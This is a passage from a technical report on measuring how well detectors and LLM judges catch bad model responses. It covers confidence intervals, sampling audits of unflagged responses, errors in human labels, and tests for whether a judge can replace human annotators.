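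Detector A still has an 82% chance of having the higher recall, according to a calculation in the style of Bowyer and colleagues that uses flat priors and ignores the pairing. A developer who has to choose one today should choose A if the two detectors have similar false-positive rates and costs. But this evidence is too weak for a paper to claim that A is better.

If detector A catches 40 of 50 bad responses and detector B catches 30, whether the difference is statistically significant can depend on how many responses both catch. If A catches everything that B does and ten more, the p-value is 0.002. If A catches 20 that B misses and B catches 10 that A misses, it is 0.10. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the two recalls, so it helps if researchers publish each detector's verdict on each response.

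A detector can also gain recall just by flagging more responses. *Auditing the Judge* therefore makes every detector flag the same number. It then compares their recalls with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the labelled responses and computes the difference in recall between the detectors on each sample.

### Intervals for precision and F1

The Wilson formula works for precision too, with the number of flags as n. In the running example, 40 of 78 flags are correct, which gives an interval of 0.40 to 0.62. The interval for specificity is much narrower, at 0.95 to 0.97, because it is calculated from 950 good responses.

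An interval for precision at a different base rate must combine the uncertainty in recall and the false-positive rate. *Classifier uncertainty* (2020) models the base rate, recall and specificity with separate beta distributions, which makes this convenient. At a base rate of 1%, the detector's expected precision of 0.17 would have an interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.22. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, since the labelled set contains only 38 false positives.

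F1 takes slightly more work because it isn't a simple proportion. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, use the fact that it depends on one. Leave out the true negatives and let F* be the share of true positives among the remaining responses:

F* = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F1 = 2F* / (1 + F*)

A developer can compute a Wilson interval for F* and convert its endpoints to F1 scores. In the running example, F* is 40/88 = 0.45, with an interval of 0.35 to 0.56. The F1 of 0.625 therefore has an interval of 0.52 to 0.72.

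In simulations, this method had coverage close to 95% even for small samples, while normal intervals were too narrow and exact ones too wide. Lam and colleagues also applied it to a classifier that detects suggestions in software forum posts. On 833 test posts, 87 of them suggestions, the F1 was 0.740, with an interval of 0.669 to 0.801. The other methods gave nearly the same interval. On a test set like this, a lead of two or three points in F1 is weak evidence that one detector is better, unless a paired comparison supports it.

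Goutte and Gaussier proposed a Bayesian alternative in 2005, and Idiap Research Institute's *Source code for credible.bayesian.utils* (2023) implements it. Precision gets a beta distribution with parameters TP + λ and FP + λ, and recall gets one with TP + λ and FN + λ. The value of λ sets the prior, with 1 for a flat one and 0.5 for the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. For F1, the program draws two random numbers:

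- u from a gamma distribution with shape TP + λ and scale 2
- v from a gamma distribution with shape FP + FN + 2λ and scale 1

Each pair gives one plausible F1, u/(u + v). The middle 95% of the values from many thousands of draws form the interval. For the running example, this interval is almost the same as the Wilson-based one. The share of draws in which one detector's value is larger than another's estimates the probability that its F1 is higher. This simple comparison treats the detectors as if they had been tested on separate data.

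Many researchers use the bootstrap because it works for any statistic. A program draws 1,000 responses with replacement from the 1,000 labelled ones, computes F1 or recall, and repeats this thousands of times. But the resamples can only contain bad responses that are already in the labelled set. If there are three and the detector caught all of them, recall is 1 in every resample that contains a bad response, so the interval has no width. About 5% of the resamples contain no bad responses, so their recall is 0/0, which is undefined. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 were too narrow on small sets, while Bayesian intervals had about the right coverage.

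### Responses that fail together

All these intervals assume that the responses are independent. Suppose the 50 bad responses in the running example came from ten prompts, five from each, and the detector caught all five from eight prompts and none from the other two. The interval for its recall should then be based on ten prompts rather than 50 responses, which would widen it from 0.67 to 0.89 to about 0.49 to 0.94.

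Such clusters also arise when a judge checks several criteria for each response, because one misreading can make several verdicts wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend a clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole responses together with all their verdicts. The bootstrap can then also resample the criteria within each response. The resampled unit should match the statistic, which means criteria for a macro average over criteria and responses when each response has a single verdict.

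A clustered bootstrap still needs a reasonable number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues tested a normal interval with a similar correction for clustering, and it failed to reach the stated coverage on small sets. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate reached that coverage at every sample size. However, they simulated the data from that same model, so it may perform less well on real clusters.

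Even a correct interval covers only some sources of random variation. Resampling the responses, for example, doesn't show how much an LLM judge's verdicts vary between runs. Fiedler asks researchers to state whether their intervals reflect the choice of test responses, the choice of human-labelled responses, repeated runs of the judge or some combination. But LLM-judge evaluations typically report a single estimate without any interval, according to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

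### Labelling only what the detector flagged

The easiest way to check a detector in use is to label the responses it flags. In the running example, people would read 78 responses and find 40 bad ones, which gives the precision. They couldn't calculate recall, because the bad responses the detector missed are among the 922 that nobody read.

Suppose the developer also labels a random 100 of the 922 and finds one bad response. At that rate, the detector missed about 9.2 bad responses in the 922, so the estimated recall is 40/49.2, or 0.81. But the 95% Wilson interval for 1 in 100 runs from 0.2% to 5.4%, or about 2 to 50 misses, so recall could be anywhere from about 0.44 to 0.96.

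The number of bad responses found in such an audit has a very large effect:

| Bad responses found in 100 | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.68 |

The 922 unflagged responses contain ten misses, and an audit of 100 would find none of them about 32% of the time, making the detector's recall appear perfect. By the rule of three, that result would be compatible with up to about 28 misses, which would mean a recall of about 0.59. Webber notes that people who evaluate their own system have a perverse incentive to audit fewer responses, because a smaller audit is less likely to find a miss.

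Webber studied this problem in searches of legal archives, where the search corresponds to the detector and relevant documents correspond to bad responses. Estimated recall can be wrong on average as well as noisy. In one of his examples, a search returned 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and missed 3,000 relevant documents among the other 100,000, so the true recall was 0.25. If people labelled a sample of 100 documents from each group, the estimated recall would average 0.31, because samples with few misses raise the estimate more than samples with many misses lower it.

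Ordinary intervals for recall also fail here because people label the two groups at different rates. In simulations based on real legal searches, nominal 95% intervals that ignored this contained the true recall only 70% of the time. Intervals from Webber's recommended method contained it 95% of the time. The method draws a plausible number of relevant documents for each group from a Bayesian model, computes the recall, and repeats this 40,000 times. For one team in a 2009 evaluation with an estimated recall of 0.78, it gave an interval of 0.45 to 0.93. A normal approximation gave 0.49 to 1.07, although the team's recall had to be below 1 because it was known to have missed some relevant documents.

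Most of the labels should usually go to unflagged responses. Webber found that spending 20% of the labels on the returned documents and 80% on the rest gave reasonably narrow intervals for recall in a range of situations, but made the estimate of precision worse. An audit still has to be large. If people had checked all the flags on a bigger batch with the same failure rates, labelling 1,500 unflagged responses and finding 16 misses would narrow the interval for recall to about 0.72 to 0.87.

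### Stratified samples and their limits

In a random audit, most labels go to responses that are obviously fine. Stratified sampling avoids some of this waste. The developer divides the responses into groups, or strata, by a score that suggests how likely they are to be bad, and labels a larger share of the suspicious groups. To estimate the total number of misses, the developer multiplies the share of bad responses found in each group by the group's size, then adds up the results. Without this reweighting, misses would look far too common.

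For example, suppose 8 of the 10 misses are among the 122 unflagged responses with the most suspicious scores, and the other 2 are among the remaining 800. The developer labels 60 of the 122 and finds four bad responses, then labels 40 of the 800 and finds none. The developer therefore estimates 122 × 4/60 ≈ 8 misses and a recall of 40/48, or 0.83. Dividing the 100 labels this way would reduce the standard error of the estimated number of misses by about a quarter compared with a random audit.

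The score used for grouping can come from a poor classifier. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes stratified sampling for the recall figures that online platforms report. It explains that a bad classifier makes the sampling less efficient but can't bias the estimated number of violations, because people make the final decision on every sampled comment. Because recall is a ratio, its estimate can still be slightly biased in small samples, as in Webber's example.

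The same method can estimate precision when there are too many flags to check every one. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) used it on a program that flags people who appear in both the training and test data of face-recognition systems. The study divided the flags into six bands by similarity score and checked ten from each, plus 20 more from each of the two bands nearest the threshold, where mistakes seemed most likely. To estimate overall precision, it weighted each band's precision by the number of flags in that band.

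Reweighting becomes unreliable when a very large group gets few labels. In the example above, each of the 40 labeled responses from the group of 800 stands for 20 responses. If one of the 40 had been labeled bad, the estimated number of misses would have risen from 8 to 28, and recall would have fallen from 0.83 to 0.59. *Agile Modeling* (2023), a study of building image classifiers quickly, did not reweight because the weight for the large group of low-scoring images would have been extreme. Its test set is useful for comparing classifiers on hard cases, but precision and recall measured on it don't describe performance in real use.

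More elaborate methods give each response its own chance of selection. Marchant and Rubinstein's method updates these chances as labels come in, and it matched or beat the alternatives, including ordinary stratified sampling, on six of seven test problems. But it depends on a model of where the positives are likely to be, and a detector's unknown failures may be among responses where no model predicts them.

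*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a method that makes a model's failures more common, samples them, and reweights the results to estimate how often the original model fails. The method worked for failure rates down to a few in 100,000. But when the amplified samples contained few of the failures that occur in normal use, some estimates were far too low. Others were far too high because one rare failure, sampled once, dominated the estimate. Labelling more of the low-scoring responses reduces this risk in an audit, but stratified sampling then reduces the labelling work by less.

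## Errors and disagreement in the human labels

Annotators sometimes overlook an invented fact or mark a correct one as false, so the human labels, which this report has so far treated as the truth, can be wrong. Annotators can also disagree when nobody has made a mistake, for example about whether a joke is offensive. Careful relabelling can correct mistakes, but in a disagreement like this it only adds another opinion.

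### A perfect detector tested on imperfect labels

Suppose a detector flags exactly the 50 bad responses in the running example, but the annotators miss 10% of the bad responses and mark 2% of the good ones as bad. Their labels then compare with the flags as follows:

| | Labelled bad | Labelled good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (all truly bad) | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not flagged (all truly good) | 19 | 931 | 950 |

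The detector has made no mistakes, but it appears to have a precision of 45/50 = 0.90 and a recall of 45/64 = 0.70. Its F1 is 0.79 and its kappa is 0.78. Accuracy falls only slightly, to 0.976.

Most of the damage comes from the 2% error rate on good responses, because there are so many of them. A perfect detector's apparent recall equals the annotators' own precision, so it falls with the base rate in the same way that a detector's precision does:

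| Base rate | Apparent precision | Apparent recall | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.98 |

When 1% of responses are bad, the good responses wrongly labelled bad outnumber the bad responses labelled correctly by more than two to one. Rechecking every response labelled bad therefore takes little work when bad responses are rare, and it catches most of the mistakes. At a base rate of 5%, rereading 64 responses finds 19 of the 24 mistakes.

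If the detector and the annotators make their mistakes independently, the usual detector in the example, with a true recall of 0.80 and precision of 0.51, would appear to have a recall of 0.57 and a precision of 0.47. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the detector looks better than it should. A detector that reproduced all 24 of the annotators' mistakes would get a perfect score on every statistic and score higher than a detector that is always right. A classifier trained on the same annotators' labels could learn some of their mistakes.

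Taking the majority of three people's labels for each response helps a great deal if their mistakes are independent. With the same individual error rates, the perfect detector's apparent recall would rise from 0.70 to 0.98. The improvement is probably smaller in practice, because all three people may believe the same convincing falsehood.

Re-reading only the responses on which the detector and the labels disagree takes less work. For the usual detector, that means about 68 responses, which contain about 22 of the 24 labelling mistakes. The detector shares the remaining mistakes, so the corrected labels would slightly overstate its performance. Its measured recall would be 0.82 and its precision 0.52. The bias would be larger if the detector and the annotators shared more mistakes.

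### How corrected labels changed a ranking

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. People had labeled each example according to whether a document supports a statement. Four LLMs checked the same statements. If at least one LLM contradicted the human label, three LLM judges assessed its reasoning, and people reviewed the example only if all three judges approved the reasoning.

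Two of the paper's authors reviewed each of the remaining 344 examples. They concluded that 117 labels were wrong (6.7% of the full set), 159 examples were ambiguous (9.1%) and the LLMs were wrong on the other 68. The reviewers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples, so it was hard to tell wrong labels from ambiguous examples.

Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and ranked nine models again by macro-F1. These are the top five after the changes:

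| Model | Original labels | Rank | Corrected labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth. Every model's score rose, but MiniCheck's rose by less than eight points and o1's by almost thirteen.

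The corrections changed the "not supported" class, the equivalent of bad responses, more than the "supported" class. "Not supported" examples dropped from 869 to 693, while "supported" examples rose from 872 to 897. In one source, a set of news summaries, the "not supported" class shrank from 47 examples to 21. The two classes were nearly equal in size before the corrections, and the same error rates would have distorted recall much more in a set with few unsupported statements.

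The new ranking may overrate general-purpose LLMs. People reviewed a label only if one of these models had given a different one, so labelling mistakes that only MiniCheck would have caught stayed in the data. Seo and colleagues excluded the four LLMs used to choose the examples from the ranking, but o1 and the other general-purpose LLMs probably give many of the same verdicts. The ambiguous examples were in the set because an LLM had disagreed with their original labels. This may explain why o1 had a macro-F1 of only 9.4 against those labels, far worse than flipping a coin.

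### Agreement with the majority and agreement between people

Researchers often compare how often a judge agrees with the majority label to how often two people agree with each other. This comparison favours the judge, because majority labels contain fewer mistakes than one person's labels. Suppose five people and a judge each label a balanced yes-or-no set correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Any two of the people agree on 82% of the items, but the judge agrees with the people's majority label on 89%. A judge that is right only 83% of the time would still agree with the majority label on 82%.

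Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Beyond Correlation*, show how such a comparison can mislead. In one of their datasets, MNLI, five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model, did the same. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the whole set and for groups of items on which people agreed to different degrees:

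| Items | Share | Between people | Judge and majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge does worse than people on the items where the right answer is clearest. Over the whole set, it seems to agree with the majority as well as people agree with each other, but only because it appears to do better than people on the disputed items. Elangovan and colleagues also simulated a program that labels at random. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no item, the program always agrees with one of them, so on these items it seems to agree with people more than they agree with each other.

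The split by agreement exaggerates the judge's weakness, though. People have an alpha of 1.00 on the unanimous items by definition, and a sixth person would presumably have disagreed with some of those labels. For a fairer comparison, we can use the published shares to leave out each person in turn and keep only the items on which the other four agree. The fifth person contradicts the four about 8% of the time, and the judge does so about 12% of the time. The judge is therefore somewhat worse than a person, which isn't apparent from the two overall alphas.

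The choice of human reference can also change which judge looks best. On the summaries whose relevance people disagreed about most, Mistral Large had the highest Spearman correlation with the median human rating (0.42). When the reference was a single annotator's rating, Claude 3 Sonnet had the highest correlation (0.22).

As with rare yes-or-no labels, alpha can be misleadingly low when nearly all the human ratings are the same. Elangovan and colleagues examined 60 chatbot replies that three people and Llama 3 70B had rated from 1 to 3:

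| Quality rated | Replies with a human median of 3 | Judge's median also 3 (approximate) | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintains context | 100% | 80% | −0.07 |
| Natural | 100% | 60% | −0.20 |
| Engaging | over 96% | 30% | −0.02 |

The judge matched the human median on about four replies in five, even though an alpha of −0.07 suggests complete failure. The alpha closest to zero belongs to the quality on which the judge matched people least often. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting several kinds of statistic, splitting the results by human agreement and plotting the ratings, which makes the imbalance obvious here.

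### When more than one answer is acceptable

A person may also have to choose one label when two seem reasonable. Suppose ten people read a response, and four consider it harmless, two consider it toxic, and four find either label defensible. If the four who accept either label choose "harmless", the majority label is "harmless" by eight to two. A judge could assess the response the same way as these ten people but choose "toxic" whenever both labels are defensible, and it would then count as wrong.

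*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking raters for every label they consider reasonable. In the example, six of ten people would include "toxic", as would the judge in six of ten runs, so the people and the judge would agree. The usual labels can't reveal this, because a vote of eight to two could also come from eight people who are certain that the response is harmless. The paper proves that the full set of acceptable labels can be recovered from single choices only if the instructions tell raters what to do when several labels fit.

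Guerdan and colleagues compared eight LLM judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and fluency. Each judge rated every item ten times by choosing a single label and ten times by listing all acceptable labels. The human data contained only single choices, so they modelled the missing answers by assuming that a certain share of the people who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this share over the range they had observed in the judges.

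On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by agreement with people's single choices. Mistral Small ranked first when the ranking used the modelled sets of acceptable labels instead. Claude's decisions about which content to filter were 30% less consistent with the human decisions than Mistral's were. For summary fluency, choosing a judge by one common agreement measure added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. The usual statistic did pick the best judge in other cases, such as one comparison on SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI.

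These results show only how much the form of the question could matter, because nobody asked the human raters for every answer they found acceptable. The judges themselves differed widely. On fluency, the estimated chance that a judge who chose the negative label would also accept the positive one ranged from about 10% to 53%.

The simplest remedy Guerdan and colleagues recommend is to tell raters how to handle unclear cases, for example by adding a defined "maybe" option. If single-choice labels already exist, they suggest collecting both kinds of answer for a small subset. In their simulations, 100 such items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete data. A developer must still decide whether the detector should flag a response that is bad under only one reasonable reading. Flagging it may well suit a team that filters medical advice but may not suit one that counts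 factual errors.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a yes-or-no answer to the question of whether a judge can replace a human annotator. The test compares the judge with each person by how well they agree with the remaining people:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same random sample. The authors recommend 50 to 100 items, with 30 as the minimum for the standard version.
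2. Leave out one person. For each item, calculate the share of the other people who chose the judge's label, and the share who chose the left-out person's label. For numerical scores, use the distance from the others' scores instead.
3. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the left-out person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the person's figure minus a tolerance, ε. The authors suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because a cheap judge saves more when the people it replaces are expensive.
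5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for multiple tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people, which means two out of three.

Calderon and colleagues ask for at least three human annotators, because with two the test would only show which of them the judge resembles more. They tried six LLMs on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one LLM passed with some prompting method.

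A judge can pass the test even if it is worse than a person. For example, three experts and a judge label 100 responses. All four agree on 70, and the judge disagrees with all three experts on 15. On the other 15, one expert disagrees with the other two and the judge agrees with the majority. Each expert is in the minority on five of these. Each expert therefore does better than the judge on 15 responses and worse on 5. With ε = 0.2, the judge still counts as beating all three experts and passes, but with ε = 0.1 it fails.

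Passing also doesn't show that the judge can find rare bad responses. If three experts agree perfectly on 100 responses, five of them bad, a program that never flags anything ties with each expert on 95 and loses on five. It passes with ε = 0.2 and even 0.1. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In their data on the factual consistency of summaries, 89% of the majority ratings were 5, and a judge that always answered 5 would pass. Mistral 7B passed on this quality, although its ratings of the summaries had an overall correlation of only 0.12 with people's.

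They suggest weighting each item by the inverse frequency of its majority label. The five bad responses together would carry as much weight as the 95 good ones, and the program that never flags a response would fail. But the effective sample size would fall from 100 to about 19, so a fair test needs a larger sample or more bad responses.

The test's result also depends on who the annotators are. A judge can pass because they were careless, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to describe the annotators, report how well they agreed and use a small ε if agreement was low.

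In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), who include all three people who proposed the original test, have since proposed a version that doesn't need the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws at least three human labels per item, replaces one of them with the judge's label and checks how far alpha falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10% for the standard number of labels. In the example with three experts, the program that never flags would fail this test because alpha would drop from 1 to about 0.48. In tests on 20 datasets, 18 judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompting method and in 95 with each judge's best method. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test if alpha between people is below 0.2, because there is then little agreement for the judge to preserve.

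### Is human agreement a ceiling or a baseline?

A judge can score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other, though papers sometimes treat that rate as the maximum. In the earlier example, two people who were each right 90% of the time agreed on 82% of the items, but a judge that was always right would match the majority vote of five such people on 99%.

Graded scores work similarly. If single ratings by two people have a correlation of R₁, and their errors are independent, the highest correlation that a judge could be expected to reach with the average of k people is:

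√(k·R₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·R₁))

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) applies this formula to SummEval, a set of 1,600 rated summaries. For relevance, the correlation between two experts was 0.45, but the highest correlation a judge could reach with the average of three experts was 0.85.

Even this ceiling can be misleading, since it assumes that the raters are consistent about the right thing. Five crowdworkers had also rated the SummEval summaries. Narayanan compared both groups with the same judge, Qwen2.5-32B, on four qualities:

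| Pearson correlation | Experts' average | Crowdworkers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.43–0.61 | 0.03–0.07 |
| One member with the rest of the group | 0.60–0.93 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Ceiling from the formula | 0.85–0.98 | 0.91 |

The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. But a reader who saw only the crowdworkers' ratings would conclude that the judge was useless, because the crowdworkers agreed with each other fairly well. Their ratings depended partly on the source article and hardly at all on which system had written the summary, so they were unsuitable for comparing systems. Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right. It was also easier for the experts to agree, because they could see each other's first ratings before giving their final ones.

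Human agreement is more useful as a baseline, provided that the judge and a person are compared with the same people. The alternative annotator test does this by leaving one person out of the group and comparing both that person and the judge with the rest. For the relevance of summaries, one expert's ratings had a correlation of 0.595 with the average of the other two experts' ratings, and the judge's had 0.594 with the average of all three. An average of three ratings is less noisy than an average of two, so the judge had the easier test, and the nearly equal correlations don't show that it did as well as the expert.

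A detector of bad responses should be compared with a person's recall and precision rather than with overall agreement, which mostly reflects the good responses. In the running example, the annotators miss 10% of the bad responses and wrongly mark 2% of the good ones, which gives them a true recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.70. The usual detector has 0.80 and 0.51, so a single annotator does better on both. Measuring this baseline requires enough bad responses and reference labels that are more reliable than one annotator's, such as the consensus of several experts who discuss each disputed response.
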